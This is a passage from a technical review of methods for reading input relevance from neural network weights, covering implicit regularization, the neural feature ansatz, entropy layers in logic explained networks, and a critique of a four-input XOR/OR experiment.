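The theorem covers regression with squared error, not classification. "Significant" here has the functional sense, so a suppressor variable is significant and a consistent procedure will keep it.

### Several classes

With several classes, an input is non-significant only if changing it leaves every class output unchanged. The significant inputs are therefore those that at least one class uses. In the four-input problem, every input matters to some class, so a perfect selector keeps all four. Because this leaves no empty columns in the first-layer weight matrix, the selector's zeros contain no information about which inputs each class uses.

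This union grows quickly with the number of classes. Suppose a network has 50 inputs and ten classes, and each class uses five inputs chosen at random. Together, the classes use about 33 inputs on average. A perfect selector would drop the roughly 17 inputs that no class uses, but each class would still ignore about 28 of those that remain. Fitting a separate network for each class would let the theorem apply to one class at a time, if its other assumptions held.

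### Training without a sparsity penalty

Training can also shrink the columns of irrelevant inputs without any penalty on the weights. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from all the training data, while minibatch gradient descent uses a small random subset. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) compares the two methods. The "support" in the title is the set of relevant inputs.

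Their main theorem concerns linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them, trained with squared error. It calls an input irrelevant if the input is uncorrelated with every output, and it assumes that relevant and irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated in the data. On average, one step then multiplies a first-layer weight of an irrelevant input xj by

1 − η·a·E[xj²] for full-batch descent

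1 − η·a·E[xj²] − η²·a²·c²/(2B) for minibatches of size B

Here η is the step size, E[xj²] is the mean of xj² over the data, and c depends on the fourth moments of the irrelevant inputs. In suitable coordinates, a is the sum, over all outputs, of the squared weights that the later layers apply to the hidden neuron. Smaller batches and larger steps therefore shrink the weight faster.

With full-batch descent, the shrinking can stop early. If the later layers stop using a neuron's output, a becomes zero and the neuron's incoming weights stop changing. Suppose a network has a single path with output v·u·x, where u is the first-layer weight. It is trained on two examples with x = 1 and contradictory targets, 1 and −1, so the best output is 0. If v is already 0 and u is 1, full-batch descent changes neither weight, because the two examples push v equally in opposite directions. Minibatch descent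 uses one example at a time. With the loss equal to half the squared error and a step size of 0.1, the first example moves v to 0.1, and the second moves v to −0.01 and u to 0.989. Repeating these steps gradually shrinks u, and Beneventano and colleagues find that both weights eventually reach zero.

They also calculate how rarely full-batch descent produces first-layer zeros for every irrelevant input in a "diagonal" network, where each input has its own chain of weights. Descent removes the effect of an irrelevant input by bringing one weight in its chain to zero, and under random initialisation that weight is equally likely to be in any layer. The chance that it is in the first layer for every irrelevant input is therefore at most (1/depth)^k, where k is the number of irrelevant inputs. For three layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the chance is at most 1 in 59,049, so W1 would almost never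 have zeros for all ten, even if the network ignored them perfectly.

In the experiments, the target was the sum of five inputs out of 15, or the sine of that sum. Minibatch descent and full-batch descent with weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) both shrank the columns for the irrelevant inputs towards zero, while plain full-batch descent reached a similar loss but left those columns in place. The data favored this shrinkage because every example appeared twice, with the same small random number added to the target in one copy and subtracted in the other. This produces the back-and-forth that shrinks u in the single-path network. The effect would be weaker with little noise in the data and a model that fits well.

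In a ReLU network, each neuron responds to only some of the examples, so an input can be unrelated to the remaining errors over the whole dataset but related to them among the examples that activate one neuron. Its weight into that neuron may then grow. In the ReLU experiments without weight decay, Beneventano and colleagues found that the weights from irrelevant inputs shrank for some hidden neurons but not others. They state that weight decay makes the first layer learn the support in both linear and ReLU networks.

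Weight decay is also needed to drive the first-layer weights to zero for inputs that are always zero in the training data. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are zero in every image. The gradient for their first-layer weights is therefore exactly zero, so without decay these weights keep their random starting values. W1 would then have nonzero columns for pixels from which the network has learned nothing.

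### Column norms and average gradients

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a rule for the size of the columns as well as for the zeros. They compare W1 with the average gradient outer product, a matrix that measures how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs. For outputs o(k) and training inputs x_i, it is

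G = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k ∇o(k)(x_i) · ∇o(k)(x_i)ᵀ

where ∇o(k)(x_i) is the column of derivatives of output k with respect to each input, taken at x_i. The diagonal entry of G for input j is the mean squared derivative with respect to xj, added up over the outputs. The diagonal entry of W1ᵀ·W1 is the squared Euclidean norm of column j. The neural feature ansatz, an assumption based mainly on experiments, is that after training W1ᵀ·W1 is proportional to G, or to a power of G in later versions. If it holds, column norms do reflect the network's sensitivity to its inputs.

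Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks to detect a necktie, a smile, rosy cheeks or stubble in photographs of faces, and the correlation between the two matrices was between 0.970 and 0.998 on these tasks. The median correlation was above 0.85 across 121 classification tasks with tabular data, where the first-layer weights started near zero to limit the influence of their initial values. In a network trained to detect lipstick, the largest columns belonged to pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%. The columns were a good guide to the relevant pixels here, but each face network answered a single yes/no question, so a pixel could be relevant only to that question.

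*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the ansatz for linear networks. With L layers and a suitable starting point, W1ᵀ·W1 equals the L-th root of G throughout training, and weight decay brings the two together from any starting point. For ReLU networks, the paper gives a counterexample, the function ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The natural network has one hidden neuron per input, so W1ᵀ·W1 is the identity matrix. Each derivative is 1 with probability 1/2, and both are 1 with probability 1/4, so G has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 off it. No power of G is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. The counterexample is a smaller problem for reading relevance from column norms, because the diagonals of both matrices rank the two inputs as equal.

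Tansley and colleagues also show that the ansatz can hold only because of a neuron that has no effect on the output. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0 makes W1ᵀ·W1 exactly proportional to G.

Another of their examples casts doubt on derivatives as a measure of relevance. In the function cos(100·x1)/10 + x2, x1 can change the result by at most 0.2, but the result oscillates rapidly as x1 varies. With x1 spread evenly between −π and π, the mean squared derivative with respect to x1 is 50, compared with 1 for x2.

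Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the ansatz with a formula that they derive. If training with weight decay of strength λ has converged, the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero for every first-layer weight. Multiplying that equation by W1ᵀ gives an expression for W1ᵀ·W1, whose diagonal entry for input j is

‖W1(·, j)‖² = −(1/(n·λ)) Σ_i x_ij · ∂ℓ_i/∂x_ij

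Here x_ij is the value of input j in example i, and ℓ_i is the loss on that example. A column is large if increasing the input in proportion to its value would still lower the loss. Their formula generally matched the weights more closely than the ansatz did in five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also constructed cases in which the ansatz's prediction is almost uncorrelated with the true weights.

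The same steps work for the penalties used to drop inputs. With an L1 penalty on the first layer, the left-hand side becomes the column's sum of absolute weights, and with a group lasso it becomes the column's Euclidean norm. Each column score therefore has an exact meaning under its own penalty, provided training has converged. But ℓ_i combines the errors of all the classes into a single number for each input, so the formula does not distinguish between classes.

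G has no class index either, because its definition sums over k. The hand-built network of the previous section shows what the sum hides. If its inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of being only 0 or 1, the mean squared derivatives are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not-y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| not-z | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
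| Sum (diagonal of G) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the outputs swaps the rows for the classes and leaves the bottom row unchanged. Even if W1ᵀ·W1 matched G exactly, it could reproduce only the bottom row. Computing the rows for the individual classes from the derivatives is easy, but it requires the whole network and a set of inputs at which to evaluate it.

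## How a concept-score matrix is built

In Barbiero and colleagues' network, an entropy layer gives each class its own first-layer weight matrix and uses it to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each input. These scores form the concept-score matrix, which has one row per class and one column per input.

Each input must be a concept, which has a human-readable meaning and a value from 0 to 1. A concept can be an ordinary input rescaled to that range or another classifier's prediction, as *PyTorch, Explain! A Python library for Logic Explained Networks* (2021) explains. To identify birds in photographs, for example, Barbiero and colleagues trained one network to predict attributes such as leg colour from pixels, and a second network with an entropy layer to predict species from those attributes. The scores then apply to the predicted attributes, which may differ from the bird's actual ones.

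### From weights to scores

Let W1(k, h, j) be the weight from concept j to hidden neuron h in the first layer that belongs to class k. The calculation starts with the concept's norm, the sum of the absolute weights that leave it:

γ(k, j) = |W1(k, 1, j)| + … + |W1(k, m, j)|

This is an ordinary column sum, except that all its weights serve one class. A softmax over the concepts then turns the norms for class k into shares that add up to 1:

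α(k, j) = exp(γ(k, j)/τ) / [exp(γ(k, 1)/τ) + … + exp(γ(k, d)/τ)]

The user chooses the temperature τ, a positive number, before training. At a low temperature, the concept with the largest norm takes nearly the whole share, while at a high one all concepts have nearly equal shares. If there are many concepts, most shares are tiny, so the layer divides them all by the largest to get the scores:

s(k, j) = α(k, j) / max α(k, ·) = exp(−[γmax(k) − γ(k, j)]/τ)

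Here γmax(k) is the largest norm for class k. The second expression follows because the softmax denominators cancel. A concept's score therefore depends only on how far its norm is below the largest, in units of τ, and the top concept always scores 1.

Finally, the layer multiplies each concept by its score before applying the weights:

z(k, h) = ReLU( b(k, h) + W1(k, h, 1)·s(k, 1)·x1 + … + W1(k, h, d)·s(k, d)·xd )

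Multiplying each concept by its score reduces the effect of low-scoring concepts. If a concept scores 0.04, moving it from 0 to 1 changes the neuron's sum by only 4% of the weight. Barbiero and colleagues then select the concepts that score at least 0.5 as relevant to the class.

Suppose a class has four concepts with norms of 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8. The scores at two temperatures are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
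|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Score at τ = 0.3 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Score at τ = 5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

With the same norms, two concepts pass the threshold at τ = 0.3 and all four pass at τ = 5. A concept passes if its norm is within τ·ln 2 of the largest norm, a margin of 0.21 at τ = 0.3 and 3.47 at τ = 5.

Even a concept with no weights can pass. Its norm is 0, so its score is exp(−γmax/τ). In the example, a fifth concept of this kind would score 0.001 at τ = 0.3 but 0.67 at τ = 5, even though the class output cannot depend on it. Barbiero and colleagues write that the network drops a concept as its norm approaches zero, which is true of the network's output but not necessarily of the concept's score.

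The researchers chose the temperature τ separately for each of four datasets, searching for settings that made both the network and its logical formulas accurate. They settled on 0.7 for two datasets and 5 for the other two. For one dataset, on whether countries are electoral democracies, they also tried temperatures from 4 to 6 and varied the strength of the entropy penalty by a factor of 1,000. They describe the effects as minor. The formulas' average accuracy stayed between 85% and 90%, and their average length ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 terms. These results suggest that small changes in τ matter little, but the range is too narrow to show what would happen at 0.7. Users can't test this by changing τ in a trained network either, because the scores multiply the inputs, so a new τ would change the network's outputs.

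### The entropy penalty

During training, Barbiero and colleagues add λ times the entropy of the shares, summed over the classes, to the loss. For class k, the entropy is

H(k) = −[α(k, 1)·ln α(k, 1) + … + α(k, d)·ln α(k, d)]

The entropy is 0 if one concept has the whole share, and it reaches its maximum, ln d, if all d concepts have equal shares. With four concepts, the maximum is 1.39. For the norms in the example, the entropy is 0.81 at τ = 0.3 and 1.38 at τ = 5.

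Unlike an L1 penalty, the entropy penalty depends only on the differences between norms, and it can push a norm up as well as down. Its derivative with respect to γ(k, j), leaving out λ, is

−[α(k, j)/τ]·[ln α(k, j) + H(k)]

The penalty therefore raises a concept's norm if its share is above exp(−H) and lowers it if its share is below. In the example at τ = 0.3, exp(−H) is 0.44 and the shares are 0.56, 0.40, 0.02 and 0.01. The penalty raises the first norm and lowers the other three, including the norm of x2, even though x2 passes the threshold. If the class needs x2, only the classification loss keeps it in use. An XOR class needs two concepts, and if these have equal shares, its entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.69.

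Barbiero and colleagues also considered an L1 penalty on the norms, but found in the four-input problem that it did not lower the scores of unrelated concepts enough. This may be because an L1 penalty shrinks the largest norm along with the others. Under the score formula, once the largest norm falls below 0.69·τ, every concept passes, whatever its weights.

### Reading a logical formula from the network

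A score does not show whether a concept counts for or against a class, because the norm ignores signs. It also does not show how the concepts combine. To find both, Barbiero and colleagues run a set of examples through the trained network and write a truth table for each class. Each row contains the selected concepts for one example and the class output, with all values of at least 0.5 set to 1 and smaller values set to 0. They turn each row whose output is 1 into a statement that joins its concepts with AND, putting NOT before those that are 0. They then join these statements with OR to get a formula for the class.

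Suppose the class in the example is y, the XOR of x1 and x2. At τ = 0.3, only these two concepts enter the table, and the formula is

(x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2)

At τ = 5 the table includes all four concepts. If the data contain all sixteen combinations, eight of them have output 1, which gives eight statements. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard simplification method, reduces these to the same formula as before, because x3 and x4 take every combination of values in the rows where y is 1. Simplification can thus remove concepts that were selected unnecessarily, but only if the data contain enough combinations. If x3 and x4 were 0 in every example where x1 and x2 differ, "NOT x3" and "NOT x4" would stay in the formula.

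Leaving out a concept that matters is harder to repair. If only x1 passed, each value of x1 would have some examples with y = 1 and some with y = 0. Joining all the statements for y = 1 would give "x1 OR NOT x1", which is always true. Identical rows with different outputs therefore suggest that the network uses information missing from the table. Rounding can also cause such conflicts. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, the concept values (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1). They suggest splitting a concept into finer ones where this is a problem.

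On large datasets, the method uses only some of the rows. It ranks the statements by how many examples each one covers and adds them in that order until the formula's accuracy on held-out data stops improving. For the black-billed cuckoo, the resulting formula was "grey legs AND brown crown". Such a formula approximates the network, so a user still has to check how often the two agree.

### What a separate first layer for each class changes

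The concept score is still computed from column sums of first-layer weights, but each column sum now belongs to one class. If y and z swap functions, as in the hand-built network, their first layers therefore swap too. Their rows in the concept-score matrix then swap, as they should.

This works only if the later layers keep the classes separate. In the code that Barbiero and colleagues published, each class has its own weights all the way to its output. They mention that classes could also share the later layers, which is harmless if each class's hidden neurons pass through the shared weights separately. If a later layer mixed neurons from different classes, class y could depend on a concept through the first layer of class z, and the row for y would not capture that dependence.

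Giving each class its own first layer takes more weights than sharing one layer across classes. The bird network distinguishes 200 species using 108 attributes, with ten hidden neurons per species, so it has 216,000 first-layer weights. A single shared layer of ten neurons would have 1,080.

The damping also means that a low score reduces what reaches the hidden neurons, whereas a small column sum in an ordinary network only describes the weights. Later weights can still amplify what gets through, so a low score does not prove that a concept is unimportant.

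### Failures that remain

Cancellation can still produce a completely wrong selection. For example, an entropy layer with τ = 0.3 could contain the two neurons for y from the hand-built network, with incoming weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on x1 and x2. It could also contain two identical neurons with a weight of 1.2 on x3, whose contributions to y cancel. The norms are then 2, 2, 2.4 and 0, so x1 and x2 score 0.26 and x3 scores 1. If the output weights of the first two neurons are multiplied by 3.8 to make up for the damping, y is still exactly the XOR of x1 and x2, but only x3 passes.

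An L1 penalty on all layers would remove this cancelling pair, but the entropy penalty can make it worse. Without the pair, the entropy is 0.70. Raising the norm of x3 to 4 would lower it to 0.02, because entropy falls as the weights concentrate on one concept, whether or not the output depends on that concept. The output weights for x1 and x2 would then have to be about 790. Training is unlikely to produce such large weights from an ordinary starting point, especially with weight decay, but the entropy penalty does not prevent this.

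Rescaling is still a problem, but in a different form. Dividing an entropy layer's raw weights by 10 changes the scores and therefore the function, and later layers may be unable to correct the change. To keep the function the same, the damped weights (W1·s) and the biases must be divided by 10 and the output weights multiplied by 10. In the example with τ = 0.3, this requires new norms of about 0.2, 0.157, 0.0068 and 0.0028. The scores become 1, 0.87, 0.53 and 0.52, so all four concepts pass instead of two, although the network's outputs are unchanged.

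The entropy penalty helps here because the rescaled version has an entropy of 1.34 instead of 0.81. How much it helps depends on λ, which Barbiero and colleagues set from 0.0000001 on one dataset to 0.001 on another.

Unlike an L1 penalty, the entropy penalty favours putting all the weight on one of two identical concepts, such as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit after rescaling. The entropy layer may then give one copy a score near 1 and the other a score near 0, and which one gets the high score can depend on the random starting weights. Suppressor variables can also get high scores, since the class output depends on them.

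If training applies a softmax across the classes, as in the published code example, the network could also add the same function of x3 to every class's score. Each class could then have a high concept score for x3 even though x3 affected no prediction.

### Explaining a network that already exists

The entropy layer has to be in place before training. In an ordinary network, all classes share the first layer, so applying the norm and score formulas to it after training would give a single row of scores for all classes. Training also would not have damped the low-scored inputs.

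A user can instead train a new network with an entropy layer to reproduce the existing network's outputs. *Logic Explained Networks* describes using such networks both to classify data directly and to explain another classifier. Other explanation methods also use the entropy layer. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) uses it to extract logical formulas that explain graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them.

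Scores computed from an imitation network may not apply to the original. For example, if the data include each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the original network may use Celsius and the imitation Fahrenheit, and the two could still agree on every patient. When concepts are strongly correlated, close agreement between the networks' outputs is therefore weak evidence that they use the same inputs. Testing both networks on combinations of values that do not occur in the data could reveal the difference.

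### SparXnet and Linear Lens

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, also put a softmax with a temperature in the first layer, but they apply it separately to the weights entering each hidden neuron. Their model, SparXnet, replaces ordinary first-layer weights with

W1(h, j) = exp(w(h, j)/τ) / [exp(w(h, 1)/τ) + … + exp(w(h, d)/τ)]

where the numbers w(h, j) are trainable. The weights into each neuron are positive and add up to 1. Ideally one of them ends up close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so that the neuron selects a single input. A small network then learns a function f(h) of that neuron's value, and the output is a weighted sum of these functions. With several classes, the weights in that sum could differ by class, which would show through which inputs each class's score is computed.

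Because the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, it cannot represent XOR, where the effect of x1 depends on x2. Ledent and Liu read an input's importance from the output weight of its function. Doubling f(h) and halving its output weight therefore changes the input's measured importance without changing the prediction.

In SparXnet, Ledent and Liu start the softmax temperature high, so that no neuron settles on a wrong input too early, and gradually lower it to 1% of its initial value during training. In simulations with one informative input and between two and five noise inputs, the model selected the informative one every time. They acknowledge that the softmax does not always select a single input, so some neurons use a mixture. Two neurons can also select the same input.

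*Linear Lens* (Danish, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, which works on networks that are already trained. For each first-layer neuron h and input j, it averages the absolute value of W1(h, j)·xj over the data, then divides by the neuron's total over all inputs. This measure stays the same if an input's units change and its weights are adjusted to match, or if a hidden neuron is rescaled, so it avoids two weaknesses of column sums.

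The resulting matrix has a row for each neuron instead of each class, so swapping the outputs y and z in the hand-built network would not change it. To connect inputs with outputs, Danish and colleagues repeat the calculation through the later layers. Because they average absolute values, two neurons whose contributions cancel would still appear influential.

They also use the entropy of each neuron's row to describe what the neuron responds to. A neuron counts as responding to one input if its entropy is more than 1.645 standard deviations below the layer's average, and as "dead" if it is equally far above. They report that over 90% of first-layer neurons in networks that forecast energy use fall in between, and conclude that most neurons respond to several inputs. However, 90% of any normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so a layer in which every neuron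 responded mainly to one input could produce much the same percentage.

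## Controlled experiment: L1-pruned weights and concept scores on a four-input problem

In an appendix, Barbiero and colleagues compare three networks on the four-input problem to find out what the entropy layer and the entropy penalty each contribute. Part of the outcome follows from theory, because swapping two outputs of an ordinary network leaves its first-layer matrix unchanged. But when each class has its own first layer, theory can't predict whether training with an L1 penalty will remove the weights a class does not need or leave some of them in place.

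### The eight rows of data

The dataset is small enough to give in full. The table lists the inputs and classes that equal 1 in each row, and all the others are 0:

| Row | Inputs equal to 1 | Classes equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | not-y, not-z |
| 2 | x2 | y, not-z |
| 3 | x1 | y, not-z |
| 4 | x1 and x2 | not-y, not-z |
| 5 | none | not-y, not-z |
| 6 | x4 | not-y, z |
| 7 | x3 | not-y, z |
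| 8 | x3 and x4 | not-y, z |

Class y is the XOR of x1 and x2, and class z is the OR of x3 and x4. The appendix calls z an OR, but its formula uses the symbol for AND. The data follow OR. The error does not change which inputs z depends on, since AND also depends on both x3 and x4.

The first four rows contain every combination of x1 and x2, with x3 and x4 at 0. The last four do the same for x3 and x4, with x1 and x2 at 0. The all-zero row therefore appears twice, and only seven of the sixteen possible input patterns occur. Neither x1 nor x2 is ever 1 in the same row as x3 or x4.

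These rows are enough to establish which inputs y needs. Changing only x1 or only x2 from the all-zero row changes y, so any function that fits the data must use both, and these two inputs are sufficient to determine y. By the same reasoning, z needs only x3 and x4.

But a network can fit y on all eight rows and also use x3. Nine input patterns are missing from the data, so 2^9, or 512, yes/no functions match y on every row, and only eight of them ignore x3. Training does not choose among these functions at random, but a perfect fit to the eight rows is still no evidence that the network ignores x3.

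### The three networks and their results

All three networks had two hidden layers, with 20 and 10 ReLU neurons. Barbiero and colleagues trained each for 18,000 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate, or step size, of 0.0001 and a penalty coefficient λ of 0.0001. The networks differed as follows:

| Model | First-layer weights | Inputs multiplied by concept scores | Penalty | Temperature τ |
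|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shared by all classes | No | L1 | Does not apply |
| B | Separate for each class | Yes | L1 | Not stated |
| C | Separate for each class | Yes | Entropy | 0.3 |

Model A had 80 first-layer weights and 320 weights in total, not counting biases. Models B and C each had 320 in the first layer alone. If their classes also had separate later layers, as in the researchers' published code, each model had 1,160 weights to fit 32 target values. That is far more than the problem requires, so many of the weights could be unused.

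The L1 penalty only partly pruned A's first layer, and the remaining weights did not show which inputs each class depended on. B's concept-score matrix was readable, but it gave x3 a score of about 0.99 for y, which does not depend on x3. C's matrix correctly identified x1 and x2 as the inputs that matter for y, and x3 and x4 as those that matter for z.

The swap argument made the result for A certain before training began. Summing path products through all three layers would have given A a table with one row per class, without further training. The experiment instead compares only A's first layer with the scores of B and C, which is a harsher test of A than using all its weights.

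The results for B and C are more informative because theory did not determine them. Barbiero and colleagues take them as evidence that an L1 penalty does not lower the scores of inputs "uncorrelated with the predicted category" enough, and that the entropy penalty shrinks those scores to zero.

### x3 is correlated with y

The class y does not depend on x3, but the two are correlated in these eight rows. When x3 is 1, y is 1 in neither of the two rows, and when x3 is 0, y is 1 in two of six, so the correlation is −1/3. The class does depend on x1. When x1 is 1, y is 1 in one of two rows, and when x1 is 0, y is 1 in one of six, so the correlation is +1/3. Thus x3 is as strongly correlated with the class as x1 is, but in the opposite direction.

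Weight size in a linear model would not distinguish the inputs either. The least-squares fit to y gives x1 and x2 weights of 1/6 and x3 and x4 weights of −1/6, so all four weights have the same absolute value.

Using all sixteen patterns would remove the association between x3 and y, but it would also reduce the correlations of x1 and x2 with y to zero. Correlation with the class is therefore the wrong standard for this problem in either dataset. Input x3 is different because it adds no information about y once x1 and x2 are known.

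A network may still benefit from using x3. Barbiero and colleagues' experiments used cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This loss keeps falling as that probability rises, so a network that already classifies every row correctly can lower the loss further by treating x3 as evidence against y.

An example with an ordinary network shows that the L1 penalty in this experiment was too weak to discourage this. Suppose the score for y is −4 (a probability of 1.8%) in every row where y is 0. Adding a path from x3 to y through two unused neurons, with weights of 1, 1 and −1, lowers the score to −5 in the two rows where x3 is 1. If the loss is an average over the eight rows, it drops by about 0.0029, while the three new weights add only 0.0003 to the penalty. The path lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty unless the network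 already gives y a probability below about 0.2% in those two rows.

### What a score of 0.99 could mean

A score of 0.99 means that the norm of x3 was within 0.01·τ of the largest norm for y, or 0.003 at τ = 0.3. The layer therefore passed x3 on to the hidden neurons almost undamped, but the score doesn't measure what the later layers did with it.

The network may have used x3 as evidence against y, as in the example above. If so, x3's high score was accurate, and the problem was the dataset, which encouraged the network to depend on x3.

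Alternatively, y may have depended on x3 in a way that had no effect on the training rows. Consider two neurons that compute XOR but also have a negative weight on x3:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

with y = h1 + h2. In both rows where x3 is 1, x1 and x2 are 0, so both sums are −1 and y is 0, as it should be. In the other rows, x3 is 0 and drops out. All eight outputs are correct. The norms of the four inputs are 2, 2, 2 and 0, which gives x3 a score of 1 at any temperature. But if x1 and x3 are both 1 and the other inputs are 0, this network returns 0 for y, although the XOR is 1.

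Finally, the weights on x3 may have cancelled out in later layers or led into neurons that never activated. In that case, y did not depend on x3, and the score was wrong.

Running the trained network on all sixteen patterns would distinguish these cases. Two pairs of patterns in the data differ only in x3, and y is 0 in all of them. If the unrounded output for y was lower when x3 was 1, the network was using x3 as evidence. If it was the same, the next step would be to switch x3 on when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. A change in y there would show a dependence like the one in the two-neuron example. If switching x3 changed nothing in any of the eight possible pairs, its weights had no effect on y for inputs of 0 and 1.

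Inputs x3 and x4 both have a correlation of −1/3 with y, so if that association led B to use x3 as evidence against y, it should have had the same effect for x4. A high score for only one of them would suggest that the random starting weights mattered more than the association.

### How the two penalties act on the gap

The penalties' effect on the gaps between norms plausibly explains B's error and C's success. If two inputs have the same number of nonzero weights, an L1 penalty by itself lowers both norms at the same rate, so the gap doesn't change. The gap grows only if the classification loss maintains the useful input's norm while the other norm shrinks.

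The entropy penalty widens the gap directly. When the norms of x1 to x4 are 2, 2, 1.8 and 0 and τ = 0.3, x3 has a score of 0.51, just above the threshold of 0.5. The penalty then pushes the norm of x3 down with a force of 0.36·λ and the norms of x1 and x2 up with a force of 0.18·λ each.

This advantage nearly disappears when the norms are almost tied. If the norm of x3 is 1.997 instead of 1.8, its score is 0.99, and the force pushing it down is only about 0.004·λ. A network with the entropy penalty that reached such a tie would be slow to leave it unless the classification loss also pushed the norms apart. Whether C avoids B's error could therefore depend on its initial weights.

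The total entropy penalty for using x3 is also no larger than the L1 penalty. If x1 and x2 have equal shares and x3 is added so that all three are equal, the entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.10, which adds 0.00004 to the penalty at λ = 0.0001. With the same λ, first-layer weights on x3 with an L1 norm of 2 add 0.0002 to the L1 penalty, five times as much. A larger penalty for using x3 therefore cannot explain C's better result. The direction of the push, the temperature and chance remain possible explanations.

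Training may also have ended before the L1 penalty had shrunk every unused weight to zero. If the eight rows formed a single batch, 18,000 epochs gave 18,000 steps. Under plain gradient descent, each step would have moved an unused weight towards zero by 0.0001 × 0.0001 (the learning rate times the L1 coefficient). The total would be 0.00018, far too little to prune a weight of ordinary size. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so they can move a weight by about the full learning rate at every step, or up to 1.8 over the run. Since A lost some of its weights, Barbiero and colleagues probably used an adaptive optimiser or a separate pruning step.

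Even with an adaptive optimiser, an unused weight starts to shrink steadily only once the loss gradient on it is close to zero. A weight on x3 that improved a linear approximation to y early in training might have had too little time left to shrink to zero. B's norms at several points during training would show whether the norm for x3 was still falling at the end.

### The missing controls

B differs from A in two ways. It has separate first-layer weights for each class, and it multiplies the inputs by their scores. The comparison cannot show which change made B's matrix readable, although theory strongly suggests it was the separate weights.

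The experiment lacks a control in which each class has an ordinary L1-penalised network with no damping. The column sums from these networks would form a table with the same rows and columns as B's. If the sums for y were large for x1 and x2 and near zero for x3 and x4, separate networks with an L1 penalty would be enough to solve this problem without the entropy layer. If x3 also had a large sum, damping could not be the only cause of B's error.

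Barbiero and colleagues trained networks of roughly this kind for their comparisons on real datasets, fitting one L1-penalised ψ network per class. They describe the ψ network as having only sigmoid activations, which map each neuron's sum to a value between 0 and 1. A ψ network would be an imperfect control for this experiment because it would differ from A in its activation function and its strong pruning, as well as in its separate weights.

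An entropy layer without any penalty would be a useful second control, because the damping alone might lead the network to rely on the inputs with the largest norms. If this network also identified the right inputs, C's result would not be evidence for the entropy penalty.

The comparison between B and C comes closer to isolating one change, but the appendix doesn't give B's temperature. The default is 0.6, according to *Logic layers* in the documentation for PyTorch Explain, the researchers' Python library. If B used that default, it differed from C in both temperature and penalty.

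Applying C's temperature to B's norms would not remove the error, because a score of 0.99 at τ = 0.6 falls only to 0.98 at τ = 0.3. The change would matter more for inputs with intermediate scores. A norm 0.3 below the largest gives a score of 0.61 at τ = 0.6, which passes the threshold, but 0.37 at τ = 0.3, which does not. Training at a different temperature could also have changed the norms.

### How much one run can establish

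The appendix reports no repeated runs, so B's score of 0.99 for x3 shows that the L1 penalty can leave x3 with a high score, but not that it usually does. One failure in one run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

The complementary classes partly make up for this, because predicting not-y is the same problem as predicting y with the labels reversed. If the classes share no layers, the part of the network for not-y also starts from different random weights, so each matrix contains two separately trained rows for the XOR and two for the OR. If x3 had a low score for not-y in B, its high score for y would look like an accident of initialisation, while high scores in both rows would suggest a systematic cause.

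C's four rows are unlikely to all be right by luck. There are six ways to choose two inputs out of four, so if each row's pair had been chosen at random, the chance of all four being right would be 1 in 1,296. C's matrix is therefore reasonable evidence that an entropy layer with an entropy penalty can find the right inputs in this small problem. Finding out how often it does so, and whether the L1 penalty would do as well at τ = 0.3, would take perhaps twenty runs of each model with different starting weights.

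### Publication and a better dataset

The experiment appears only in the preprint. The version that Barbiero and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2022 cites "the Appendix" as the basis for preferring the entropy penalty to an L1 penalty, but it has no appendix, so it omits the eight rows that this conclusion is based on.

Repeating the comparison should take little programming. PyTorch Explain's *User Guide* lists ready-made functions for both penalties, so a reader could train the same entropy layer with either one.

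PyTorch Explain's *LENs tutorial* (LENs are logic explained networks) also includes an XOR example. It uses the four combinations of two relevant inputs and adds 100 dummy inputs that are 0 in every row. The dummies test the layer on more irrelevant inputs, but in one respect they are easier to reject than x3. An input that never changes cannot be associated with the class, so the network cannot use it as evidence. A low score for a dummy shows that training can remove idle weights, but not that it rejects an unnecessary input that is associated with the class.

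The simplest improvement to the original experiment would be to train on all sixteen patterns. A network that classifies them all correctly must give the same rounded answer for y whether x3 is 0 or 1. A high score for x3 would have to come from idle weights or from effects too small to change the rounded answer, rather than from a shortcut that the data allowed.

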